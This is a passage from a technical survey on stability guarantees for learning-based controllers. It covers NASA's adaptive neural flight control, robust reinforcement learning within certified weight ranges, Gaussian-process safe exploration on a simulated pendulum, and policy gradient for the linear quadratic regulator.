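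With the network off, the linear model had predicted the damaged aircraft's response well, with the main exception of the pitching caused by sideways stick movements, particularly slow ones. But the team had expected the failure to degrade the handling much more than the later ratings showed, and their simulator-based dead zones did not suit a damaged aircraft that a pilot was correcting. An accurate model of the aircraft was therefore not enough to predict how the aircraft, pilot and learner would behave together.

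### The redesigned network

NASA's revised controller, Generation 2a, removed U_dd from the network's inputs and relied more on signals from the reference model. Each axis had a single dead zone so that its weights would start and stop learning together. The team also reduced the learning rate and added a weight decay term. Burken and colleagues report that Generation 2a performed significantly better with jammed surfaces than either the earlier networks or the conventional controller.

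Larson and colleagues replayed a pilot's recorded commands from one of these flights in the simulator, with the left stabilator jammed. The simulated motion closely matched the real aircraft's. The clearest mismatch was in the yaw network's output, which was very small. In simulator tests of a healthy aircraft, several yaw weights kept growing throughout each run. The weights remained small and the aircraft handled well, so the learner's failure to converge had little effect during a test. Those runs could not show what would happen over a much longer flight.

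### Adapting every layer of a deep network

The F-15 networks had only one layer of adjustable weights, which made the cancellation in the Lyapunov proof exact. A deep network has several layers of weights, and an error in one layer changes the effect of errors in the others. A Lyapunov-derived law can still adapt all the layers in real time by replacing B_a with the gradient of the network's output, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change that output.

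For small weight errors, the gradient accounts for nearly all of the resulting output error, and the law cancels that part as before. It leaves a remainder R, which grows roughly with the square of the weight errors. Without leakage, the one-axis example becomes

dV/dt = −Ke² + e·(R − ε)

If projection keeps the weights within fixed limits, and R never exceeds r within those limits, V falls whenever |e| is greater than (r + ε₀)/K. This again guarantees that the error stays bounded. A deeper network may reduce ε₀ by representing the damage more accurately, but R can be large if the weights start far from suitable values.

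## Reinforcement learning inside a certified range of network weights

The update laws for the F-15 networks come from Lyapunov proofs, so a designer who changes a law needs a new proof. Reinforcement learning algorithms do not come from such proofs, and they improve by trying actions that may turn out badly. In a dissertation at Colorado State University, Kretchmar certified a set of network weights instead. The loop is meant to be stable under any update rule as long as every weight stays inside that set.

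The design starts from a linear controller that already stabilizes the plant. A small neural network takes the tracking error, the difference between the target and the plant's output, as input and adds a correction to the linear controller's command. If the network fails, an operator can switch it off and keep the original controller. The plant also performs reasonably from the start because the network's initial weights are small, which keeps the initial correction near zero.

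Engineers call this network the actor. A second component, the critic, has a table of estimates of how much tracking error will follow from each combination of present error and correction. Learning adjusts the actor's weights to favour corrections with lower estimated error. Only the actor sends signals to the plant, so the stability analysis need not include the critic.

### Replacing the network with uncertain gains

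Engineers use robust control theory to test a family of linear loops at once. They put everything known about the loop into one linear block, M, and everything uncertain into another, Δ, and check whether any permitted Δ could make the loop unstable. A neural network doesn't fit this scheme directly, because it is nonlinear and its weights change.

The actor computes V·tanh(W·e), where e is the tracking error, W and V are matrices of weights, and tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Kretchmar divides each tanh unit's output by its input φ to get the unit's gain, γ = tanh(φ)/φ. The gain is close to 1 for small inputs and falls towards 0 for large ones, so the graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and a line of slope 1, which is called a sector bound. Writing γ as 0.5 + 0.5δ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1, turns the network into a linear system with one unknown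 per unit. Each weight w is similarly replaced by w(1 + pδ), again with δ between −1 and 1, so it may lie anywhere within a fraction p of its present value.

A loop with one state and one tanh unit shows the effect:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v·tanh(w·x(t))

With the gain γ in place of tanh, this becomes x(t+1) = (0.5 + vwγ)·x(t). For positive weights, the factor in brackets is largest when γ = 1, so it stays below 1 for every γ if vw is below 0.5. Suppose v = w = 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25. If each weight may grow or shrink by up to a fraction p, stability requires 0.25(1 + p)² < 0.5, so p must be below √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent. Each weight can therefore lie anywhere between about 0.29 and 0.71. Inside that range x² falls at every step, however fast the weights change, so the loop is stable during learning.

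With v = w = 0.8 the equilibrium at zero is unstable, but the state stays bounded because tanh never exceeds 1 in magnitude. It settles near 1.18 or −1.18. The state also stays bounded in Kretchmar's larger loops at any fixed weights, because the correction is bounded and the linear loop around it is stable. Bad weights therefore produce a lasting oscillation or a wrong resting point, either of which could still damage a real plant.

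Because the sector bound allows γ = 0, where the network contributes nothing, the loop must pass the test without the network. The method can therefore improve a controller that already stabilizes the system, but it can't certify a network that the system needs for stability.

### The two theorems and the algorithm

The static stability theorem applies to networks with fixed weights. It assumes that the plant and the original controller are linear and form a stable loop without the network, and that the uncertain gains substituted for the tanh units cover everything those units can do. Under these assumptions, if the loop with uncertain gains passes a robust stability test, the loop with the real network is stable.

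The dynamic stability theorem adds a range for every weight. If the test passes with both kinds of uncertainty, and every weight stays within its range, the loop is stable while the network learns. Both theorems require a test that is valid for nonlinear and time-varying uncertainty. Kretchmar, Young and colleagues (2001) published the result in a journal as *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability*.

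The learning algorithm follows from the second theorem:

1. Check that the loop is stable without the network, and then with the network's initial weights.
2. Give each weight a range in proportion to its present size. Double or halve all the ranges together until one scale passes the test and another fails, then close in on the largest scale that passes, to within about 5 per cent.
3. Train the actor by ordinary reinforcement learning. When an update would take any weight outside its range, cancel that update and stop.
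4. Compute new ranges around the present weights and resume, until performance is good enough or no longer improves.

In the one-state example, suppose learning raises w to 0.7 and leaves v at 0.5. Their product is now 0.35, and each weight may move by only 20 per cent. The ranges shrink to zero as the product approaches 0.5, and learning then has to stop.

The learner can still move beyond the first range through a series of new ones. For example, it can reach the weights v = 0.25 and w = 1.5, which lie outside the first range but are safe because their product is 0.375. Kretchmar points out that the shape of the ranges affects how often the computationally intensive test must run, but changes the path of learning only if the weights approach the true limit of what the test can certify.

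### What the software could prove

Kretchmar used two tests. The older one computes the structured singular value, μ, which is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest uncertainty that would destabilize the loop:

μ = 1 / min{ σ̄(Δ) : det(I − MΔ) = 0 }

Here σ̄(Δ) is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector, and the determinant is zero when a signal can circulate through M and Δ without dying out. The search covers only uncertainties in which each unknown acts on its own signal, so the test is less conservative than one that multiplies the overall gains of the two blocks. The unknowns have size at most 1, so the loop passes if μ is below 1. In the one-state example with both weights fixed at 0.5, δ would have to reach 3 to destabilize the loop, so μ is 1/3.

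Engineers usually calculate upper bounds on μ because its exact value is rarely computable. Some of these bounds are valid for uncertainties that vary with time, but the commercial Matlab software of the day implemented only a version that assumes linear, time-invariant uncertainty. It therefore tested the loop as if each unknown kept one value for the whole run, even though a tanh unit's gain changes with its input and the weights change with learning. The circle criterion in the SLS assessment did allow the multiplier to change.

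Kretchmar acknowledges that using the software this way invalidates the proof, and that someone could construct an unstable loop that passes the μ test. Kretchmar keeps the test as an approximate indicator because it was well known, fast, and accurate in practice on these loops.

The second test restores the proof. An integral quadratic constraint, or IQC, is an inequality that the input v and output w of an uncertain component satisfy over the whole run:

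∫ z(jω)* Π(jω) z(jω) dω ≥ 0

The vector z stacks the Fourier transforms of v and w, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and the matrix Π encodes what the engineer knows about the component. Anderson, Young and colleagues work through the simplest case in their slides *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*. In that case, Π has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, and the inequality means that w carries no more energy than v. If the known block M satisfies a matching inequality in the opposite direction, with some margin at every frequency, the loop is stable and its response to outside signals has finite gain. Finite gain matters here because the learner sometimes adds random changes to its corrections to explore.

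For a tanh unit, Kretchmar took a ready-made constraint based on tanh's symmetry about zero and its slope, which lies between 0 and 1. For a changing weight, the constraint uses a constant β to limit the size of the change and a constant α to limit its speed. Anderson and colleagues explain that β sets the range of weights for which the analysis holds, and α limits the learning rate. A computer then searches for a solution to a set of matrix inequalities. Finding one proves that the system is stable, but the system may still be stable if the search fails.

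The strict guarantee therefore holds only if learning is slow. The published algorithm checks every update against the weight ranges but does not check how fast the weights change, so the user must choose a learning rate that respects α. The theorem also covers only one set of ranges at a time, and the dissertation gives no separate proof for switching from one set to the next. A few switches do little harm, because under each new certificate the state settles from wherever it is. Frequent switches could let temporary growth accumulate, as it did when a learner alternated between the stable matrices P and Q. Like any model-based proof, the theorem applies to the real plant only if the known block and the modelled uncertainty cover it.

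### Four simulated plants

Kretchmar tested the method on four simulated plants and recorded the squared tracking error before and after learning. The errors can be compared only within a row.

| Plant | Original controller | With the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One-state positioning system | 33.20 | 11.73 |
| Mass on a spring, with friction | 246.6 | 76.3 |
| Distillation column | 0.286 | 0.243 |
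| Heating coil | 0.526 | 0.518 |

The first two gains are large partly because Kretchmar deliberately gave those plants poor controllers, so that the network had something to improve. In the positioning system, the original controller corrected a tenth of the error at each step. Correcting all of it would have been optimal, and needs no learning. The example was useful because its weights are easy to plot. With a single tanh unit, training went through five sets of ranges. In the third, the weights had nearly reached the edge when they turned back, because by then the critic had learned enough to reverse the direction of the weight updates.

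The mass on a spring is the clearest test of the constraint. Kretchmar trained the network three times, once with ranges from the μ test, once with ranges from the IQC test, and once with no ranges. All three runs ended with similar weights and similar performance. But the unconstrained run passed through weights that, when held fixed, put the plant into a limit cycle. The plot of the plant's motion and control signal needs a scale of ±30, although the target stayed between −1 and 1. At those weights μ was 1.3 and the IQC search found no solution. The constraint did not reduce final performance on this plant, and it kept the learner away from weights that would have been unacceptable on real equipment.

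A distillation column separates two chemicals, and two flows control the two concentrations. It is hard to control because it responds about 140 times as strongly when the flows change in opposite directions as when they change together. A controller designed to cancel this interaction had an error of 0.019 on the design model. To imitate a real column, Kretchmar raised the effect of one flow by 20 per cent and lowered that of the other by 20 per cent. A one-unit step in one target then sent that concentration to 6.5 and the other above 7, and the error rose to 0.646. A robust controller, designed for all columns within those 20 per cent limits, had an error of 0.257 on the model and 0.286 on the altered column.

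Adding the network reduced the error on the altered column by a further 15 per cent. Training took 500,000 steps of one second each, which would be nearly six days on a real column. Kretchmar reports that the gain was hard to achieve because it depended heavily on the learning settings. Without the ranges, learning again passed through unstable controllers, including one with a μ of 1.2. The final μ was 0.22 when the ranges were used.

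The run in the dissertation had no strict guarantee of stability because it relied on the μ software, so Anderson and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as learning "without losing guarantee of stability". The published diagram of the test also appears to include the network's uncertainty but not the 20 per cent uncertainty in the flows. The result is good evidence that the ranges help in practice, but much weaker evidence that the theorem applied to the run.

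The heating coil, part of a building's heating and ventilation system, was the least successful case. Its original controller was a well-tuned conventional one that responded to the error and its accumulated sum. A network that received only the tracking error made performance slightly worse (0.528). A network that also received the water flow and the coil's outlet temperatures improved performance by 1.5 per cent after two million training steps. The coil's model was nonlinear and its original controller had no stability proof, so the theorem's starting conditions were not established either.

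The group was building a real heating coil, and Kretchmar expected more room for improvement there because the tuned controller would fit the hardware less well than it fit the model. Later slides by Anderson and colleagues include an experiment with a robust controller on the finished coil, but list learning on it as work in progress. The slides' conclusions cover only simulated problems, and no hardware trial of the learning method appears to have been published since.

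*Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Anderson, Young and colleagues, 2007) extended the theory to networks with memory, which can estimate parts of the plant's state that the sensors do not measure. In a Colorado State dissertation, Knight (2008) used the stability analysis to calculate a bias term that, when added to the learning, reduces the number of computationally demanding stability tests.

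### Tighter bounds in current work

Most later research addresses only whether a network is stable once training has fixed its weights. This work has produced tighter sector bounds. If the input to a tanh unit never exceeds b in magnitude, the unit's gain is at least tanh(b)/b. *Data-Driven Stable Neural Feedback Loop Design* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this local bound, which makes the lower limit on the gain positive instead of 0.

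A positive lower limit makes it possible to certify a network that stabilizes an unstable plant. For example, the plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) is unstable without control, so it fails the older test with any network. With u = −tanh(x), the loop is x(t+1) = (1.5 − γ)·x(t), where γ = tanh(x)/x. The state shrinks if γ is above 0.5, which holds for x between about −1.91 and 1.91. A start at 1.8 returns to zero, while a start at 2 diverges. Here the local bound gives the exact region of attraction, but the guarantee is no longer global. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely in general that a deep network will stabilize a plant globally. They combine local sector bounds with IQCs for the plant's uncertainty to calculate an ellipsoid of starting states that lies inside the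 true region of attraction.

Xiong and colleagues also do without a plant model, as long as the plant is linear and the engineer has recorded its response to persistently exciting inputs. They make the stability condition a constraint on training, so the finished network satisfies it.

Two other papers are closer to Kretchmar's aim because they restrict the search as well as check its result. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* uses IQCs to derive stability conditions for networks with memory. After each learning step, it moves the parameters back into the set that satisfies those conditions. In its experiments, this method needed fewer samples and reached better final performance than ordinary policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the controller directly. Enforcing the conditions after every step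 establishes frozen stability for each network, but this does not guarantee stability if the network changes while the plant is running.

Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, limit the whole network with a single number, a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change for a given change of input. They add a network to a linear controller, as Kretchmar did, and calculate the largest bound for which every such network stabilizes the plant. An actor and critic then search among the networks within the bound. The plant may be nonlinear with varying parameters. Talukder and Kumar criticize an earlier method for requiring the learner to solve a large optimization problem at each update, which their method avoids. Their guarantee is for a fixed network, but it should extend to a changing one if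 the same Lyapunov function decreases under every network within the bound.

All these tests still reject some safe controllers. In the first one-state example, any added network with a Lipschitz bound below 0.5 is safe. The network −0.7·tanh(x) exceeds that bound, but it helps the state settle by multiplying it by a factor between −0.2 and 0.5 at each step. The test rejects this network because a Lipschitz bound does not account for the sign of the correction. A sector test would accept it, but sector tests are also conservative because they allow every tanh gain and every weight to take its worst value at the same moment, which becomes less realistic as the network grows. Local bounds are less conservative only for states near the equilibrium, and they loosen as the region the engineer wants to certify gets larger. Some newer designs need no weight ranges because the network's structure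 is stable for any weights.

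## A pendulum that explores only where recovery is assured

Kretchmar's weight ranges protect a learner only if the engineer already has a linear model of the plant and limits on its error. A learner that must discover how its plant behaves needs data from actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) proposed trying only actions from which the current controller can still, with high probability, bring the plant back. As the data accumulate, more actions qualify. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) had already used experiments to learn the region of attraction of one fixed controller. The 2017 method also improves the controller (called the policy in reinforcement learning).

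The method needs four things at the start:

- a rough model of the plant, for example from textbook physics
- a policy that stabilizes the plant near its equilibrium, though perhaps nowhere else
- a statistical model that estimates the rough model's errors and puts error bars on the estimates
- a Lyapunov function V

### Error bars from a Gaussian process

The plant follows x(t+1) = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the rough model and g is its unknown error. Berkenkamp and colleagues estimate g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values of g at two points should agree, given the distance between them. After each measurement, standard formulas give a best estimate of g and a standard deviation σ for every state and action, including those the plant has never visited.

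Suppose g has one input, σ is 1 before any data arrive, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2) for points a distance d apart. One measurement with a noise level of 0.1 reduces σ to about 0.10 at the measured point and 0.48 half a unit away. Three units away, σ remains almost exactly 1. The learner can therefore predict g near its data, but its error bars widen quickly with distance.

The error bars extend βσ on either side of the estimate. For the proof, β has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bars contain the true dynamics at every state and action and after every measurement. A sufficient value is

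β = B + 4s·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here s is a bound on the measurement noise, and γ measures how much the data could reveal about g. B, which the engineer has to supply, is an upper bound on the norm of g. The norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply than expected under the kernel.

### Testing a region on a grid

Suppose V = |x|, the plant is at x = 0.5, and the model predicts a next state of 0.3 ± 0.1. In the worst case the next state is 0.4, so V decreases by at least 0.1. If the error bars were ±0.25, the next state could be 0.55 and V could increase. The test would fail, even though V might still decrease on the true plant.

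A computer can run this test only at finitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues lay a grid over the state space and demand an extra margin at each grid point. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants (limits on the rate of change) for V, the plant and the policy, and let every state lie within τ of a grid point. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V·τ and the action by at most L_π·τ. The next state therefore changes by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. Adding the two effects on V gives

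margin = (L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π) + L_V)·τ

If all three constants are 1 and τ is 0.02, the margin is 0.06. The point at 0.5 with error bars of ±0.1 passes the test because its guaranteed decrease of 0.1 exceeds the margin. V also decreases at neighbouring points. At x = 0.48, for instance, the next state is at most 0.44. With a grid half as fine, the margin would be 0.12 and the point at 0.5 would fail the test.

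Finding one safe point is not enough, since the plant might next move to an unsafe state. The method therefore looks for the largest level set (all states where V is at most some number c) in which every grid point passes. Such a set lies inside the region of attraction. If the grid point at 0.3 failed, c would have to be below 0.3, even if every point further out passed.

The test always fails very close to the equilibrium. At x = 0.04, V would have to fall by more than 0.06, which would make it negative. The method therefore assumes that the starting policy's initial region is safe. If a later policy acts differently there, the grid test shows only that the plant reaches a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and a finer grid shrinks that neighbourhood.

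### The learning loop

The practical algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy by gradient descent to reduce its predicted long-run cost, with a penalty where V might fail to fall by the required margin.
2. Find the largest level set that passes the grid test under the new policy. If it is smaller than before, the learner can return to the old policy.
3. Among the states in this set and the actions available there, keep those whose worst-case next state is also in the set. Choose the pair with the widest error bars.
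4. Drive the plant to that state with the current policy, try the action, and add the result to the Gaussian process.

An exploratory action may raise V as long as it keeps the plant inside the certified set. If c is 0.5 and the plant is at 0.3, an action with a predicted next state of 0.35 ± 0.1 is allowed, because the policy can recover from 0.45. An action with a predicted next state of 0.45 ± 0.1 is not allowed, because the plant could reach 0.55, which is outside the set. The new data also narrow the error bars just outside the set, so some states there may pass the next test.

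This can provide stability during learning as well as frozen stability. In the idealized algorithm, V never changes and c never decreases, so every new policy makes the same function V decrease from whatever state the plant is in. The stable matrices P and Q shared no such function. Exploratory actions interrupt the decrease, so the plant may not settle until they stop.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, every certified set lies within the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the plant out of that region. They also prove that, after a finite number of measurements, the idealized learner has explored at least as much as a benchmark learner that obeys the same safety rules but can learn the effect of any safe action to within a tolerance ε. The bound on the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to 1/ε² and to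 the number of state-action pairs that the benchmark learner can reach on the grid.

### The simulated pendulum

The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base must hold upright. Its state is an angle and an angular speed. The motor's torque was limited, so beyond a certain angle no controller could stop the pendulum from falling. The rough model was linear, assumed too small a mass and left out friction. The optimal policy for this model applied too little torque and stabilized the real pendulum only in a small region around the upright position.

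The learner then trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues show this in a plot but do not give the areas. The new policy controlled the pendulum much better than the original one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

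That result is less like a continuous run on a real machine than it sounds, because the theory assumes that the learner can reach any state in the certified set to take a measurement. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method relies on manually resetting the system at each time step. This is easy in a simulator, but on hardware someone would have to place the pendulum at a chosen angle and speed before each trial.

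The implementation also departed from the theory in several ways:

- It fixed β at 2, because the theoretical error bars were too wide for efficient learning. This gives high confidence at each state separately, but not at all states together. For normally distributed errors, a bar of ±2σ holds about 95 per cent of the time. If errors at 100 states were independent, all 100 bars would hold together only about 1 per cent of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are in fact strongly related, so the true figure is higher, but nobody calculated it for the pendulum.
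- It used the policy's estimated long-run cost as V. This cost usually falls as the plant approaches its goal, though discounting future costs can break the pattern. The grid test checks the fall anyway, so a poor choice of V shrinks the certified region without making it unsafe. But if the learner recalculates V for each policy, the policies no longer share one function, and a switch is safe only if the plant is inside the new certified set at that moment.
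- It updated the policy approximately, which gave up the guarantee about exploration.
- It used local Lipschitz constants for V in place of one global constant. This speeds up exploration and does not weaken the safety guarantee.

### If an assumption is wrong

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere | The test certifies a state from which V rises, and the plant may leave the certified set |
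| The Lipschitz constants are large enough | Every grid point passes, but the plant cannot recover from some state between them |
| The starting policy is stable in its initial region | The first trial may already end in a fall |
| The noise averages zero and has a known limit | The error bars become too narrow, or shrink around a wrong value |
| The plant is deterministic and does not change | A gust pushes the plant out of the set, or wear makes old data misleading |

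In the worked example, if the plant's Lipschitz constant were 4 instead of 1, the correct margin would be 0.18, and the point at 0.5 should have failed. A sensor with a constant offset is especially misleading, because more readings reduce the learner's estimated uncertainty around a wrong value. The loop has no separate check to catch such errors before the plant leaves the safe region.

The best evidence about the error bars comes from research on SafeOpt, a related method that tunes a controller by trying one setting at a time. It uses a Gaussian process to predict whether a new setting will keep performance above a safety threshold. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function went outside the error bars at some point in about 27 per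 cent of the data sets on average, though the share varied greatly between functions. The data came from only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the bars, so much of the test concerned extrapolation, which a learner relies on when it explores.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function:

| Error bars | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Rigorous β, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |
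| Rigorous β, with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |

The rigorous β is never smaller than the assumed norm, so with the true norm it was at least 10 here. The percentages come from artificial functions and a different algorithm, so they do not carry over to the pendulum. They do show that the same shortcut can remove the protection the proof guarantees, and that a rigorous formula does not help if the engineer guesses the norm badly.

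*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive a norm bound from what they normally know about a plant. A very large guess may make the error bars so wide that the learner cannot explore at all. The paper's alternative bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, which engineers can more often estimate, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose informative trials. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm.

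### Learned Lyapunov functions, larger systems and hardware

A badly shaped V can make the certified region much smaller than the true one, because the method can certify only whole level sets. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, therefore trained a neural network as the Lyapunov function and adapted its level sets to the shape of the largest safe region, again on a simulated pendulum. A network can be designed so that V is always positive away from the equilibrium. *Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions*, a course project by Zhang (2024), uses V(x) = xᵀ(l·I + N(x)ᵀN(x))x, where l is a positive number, I is the identity matrix and N(x) is a matrix that the network computes. This design does not guarantee that V falls, so that still needs a separate check. Zhang trained the network to make V fall, which improved results on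 four simulated navigation tasks but did not prove asymptotic stability.

The grid is the main obstacle to larger systems because its number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grid by planning ahead from the current state. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and return to a known safe set under every model that fits the error bars. The plant does not have to complete the return, because the learner replaces the plan as new data arrive, so no resets are needed. In simulation, the method controlled a drone with six state variables and a car with four, and took about 32 milliseconds to compute each control sequence for the car. The proof still requires a norm bound, a noise limit and an initial safe set.

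Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many possible plants from the Gaussian process and require the policy to be safe on all of them. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, this kept every episode within the safety limit. When they used only the best estimate and ignored the error bars, the learner broke the limit on both tasks. But for two state variables, a norm bound of 5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the theory requires more than 300 billion samples. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but with fewer samples this implementation too runs without its full guarantee.

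Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. both tested their methods on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and has to drive around tyres. Wendl et al. let the learner act as long as the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of what a cautious backup policy would add, stays within a budget. Otherwise the backup takes over. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the budget throughout learning and ended with about twice the backup's reward. Vignola et al. also kept the car within its limit in three repetitions, using a policy that takes 45 numbers as input.

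These hardware results define safety differently, as a limit on the expected total cost of an episode. In the experiment by Vignola and colleagues, that cost is the energy the car loses in collisions, so a car can touch a tyre and still count as safe. Neither method comes with a proof that the car settles at an equilibrium. Both replace the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and use the networks' disagreement as the error bar, but no comparable proof supports that error bar.

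Some current work still uses the Lyapunov test. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the controller looks at each step for actions that reduce V by a set fraction even in the worst case, and chooses the one closest to a linear controller's action. An optional calibration factor widens the error bars. If no available action passes the test, the controller relaxes the requirement at a penalty, so it always has an action to apply, but V may then rise.

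## Policy gradient on a linear system, with and without a stable start

The pendulum learner tested each policy against a Lyapunov function before relying on it. Policy gradient methods, which are popular in robotics, have no such test. They estimate how a small change in each controller parameter would affect the long-run cost, then move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. On a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the cost can serve as the test, because it is infinite for every controller that does not stabilize the plant. This protects the learner only if it starts with a stabilizing controller and takes small enough steps.

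### A cost that is infinite outside the stabilizing set

The standard problem of this kind is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The plant is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), the controller is u = −Kx, and the cost of the gain matrix K is

C(K) = E[ Σ xᵀQx + uᵀRu ]

The sum runs over all future steps, and E is the average over random starting states. Q and R are positive definite matrices that penalize deviations and control effort, respectively. If the engineer knows A and B, solving the Riccati equation, a standard matrix equation, gives the best K directly. Policy gradient reaches it by repeating the update K ← K − η∇C(K), where η is the step size.

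If K does not stabilize the plant, some part of the state never decays to zero. The terms of the sum then don't shrink to zero, so the total is infinite. The cost is therefore finite exactly when K stabilizes the plant, provided that the starting states vary in every direction.

Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with u = −kx, Q = R = 1 and x(0) = 1. The state after t steps is (1.2 − k)^t, so the cost is a geometric series:

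C(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

The stabilizing set is the interval from 0.2 to 2.2, and the cost rises to infinity at both ends. The lowest cost is 1.952, at k = 0.794. At k = 0.3 the cost is 5.74 and its slope is about −51. The table shows the result of one gradient step from k = 0.3.

| Step size η | Next gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | cost 1.95, nearly optimal |
| 0.03 | 1.84 | stable, but the cost rises to 7.3 |
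| 0.035 | 2.09 | stable with a cost of 26, but the following step gives −6.6, which is unstable |
| 0.05 | 2.86 | unstable: the state changes sign and grows by 66 per cent at every step |

A program that applied the formula for C(k) without checking for stability would calculate a cost of −5.2 for the last gain, which would make that gain look like the best of all.

The slope grows roughly with the square of the cost, so the update is largest where the loop is closest to instability. At k = 0.21, the cost is 52 and a safe step size is below 0.0004. A step size of 0.01 would move the gain from 0.21 to about 52.

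### Why small steps stay stable and reach the optimum

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that exact policy gradient finds the best gain when it starts from any gain that stabilizes the system and the step size is small enough. This was not obvious because the set of stabilizing gains need not be convex, so the average of two stabilizing gains can fail to stabilize the system.

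The stable matrices P and Q from the first section provide an example. Averaging the two gains that produce them gives the closed-loop matrix [[0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]], which has an eigenvalue of 1.5, so a learner that moved in a straight line from one controller to the other would pass through unstable ones. With unit costs, the best gain gives a closed loop that multiplies both states by about 0.23, and the straight lines from P and from Q to that loop contain only stable matrices. A learner that went from one controller to the other by way of the best gain would therefore pass through only stable ones.

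Two properties of the cost keep policy gradient among the stabilizing gains. The first is that the cost rises to infinity at the edge of that set, so a step cannot cross the edge if the cost falls all the way along it. In the example, the gains that cost no more than the starting gain of 0.3 form the interval from 0.3 to 1.74, and any step size below 0.028 keeps the next gain in that interval. Ordinary optimization theory does not supply such a limit, because it assumes that a function's slope changes at a bounded rate, and the slope of the LQR cost becomes infinite at the edge. Fazel and colleagues showed that the cost nearly satisfies this assumption as long as the gain is not too close to the edge. Their safe step size shrinks as the cost of the starting gain rises.

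The second property is called gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²

Here K* is the best gain and λ is a constant that depends on the plant and the costs. The slope can be zero only at the best gain, so the learner cannot get stuck at a worse one. Gradient domination guarantees this even if the cost is not convex. The starting states again have to vary in every direction, which plays the same role as persistent excitation in adaptive control. If some part of the state is never disturbed, the cost does not measure how well the controller handles it.

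A more elaborate update, the Gauss–Newton method, does not need a small step size. With a full step it becomes policy iteration, an algorithm from the 1960s that calculates the long-run cost of the current gain, then picks the best next action assuming that gain is used afterwards. Starting from k = 0.3, the gain becomes 1.02, then 0.814, then 0.794. This method needs the most information about the plant.

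For continuous-time plants, *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Integral Control* (2026) cites the corresponding result that gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps) stays inside the stabilizing set and converges to the best gain. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) extends the analysis to a neural network that controls a plant with one state. If the network is wide enough, the starting weights are suitable and the steps are small enough, training keeps the loop stable with high probability and converges to the optimum.

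These theorems establish frozen stability. This is enough to make the loop stable during learning when the system has one state, but not when it has more, as P and Q showed.

### Gradients estimated from trials

A learner that doesn't know A and B has to estimate the gradient. Fazel and colleagues analysed a method that tries many gains, each a small fixed distance r from the current one in a random direction. It runs each gain for a limited number of steps, adds up the costs, and combines the totals into an estimate of the gradient.

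Suppose the plant above has a current gain of 0.3 and r is 0.15. The two gains to try are 0.45, which is stable, and 0.15, which is not. A 20-step trial always gives a finite cost, so the measured cost is about 60 for the unstable gain and about 2.7 for the stable one. The estimated slope is then −192, while the exact slope is −51. With a step size of 0.01, which was safe with the exact gradient, the next gain is 2.22, just outside the stabilizing set. With r = 0.05 and long trials, the estimate is −69 and the next gain is a safe 0.985. But the formula divides the difference between the two costs by 2r, so a smaller r amplifies measurement errors. At r = 0.05, if each measured cost could be wrong by 1, the slope could be wrong by 20.

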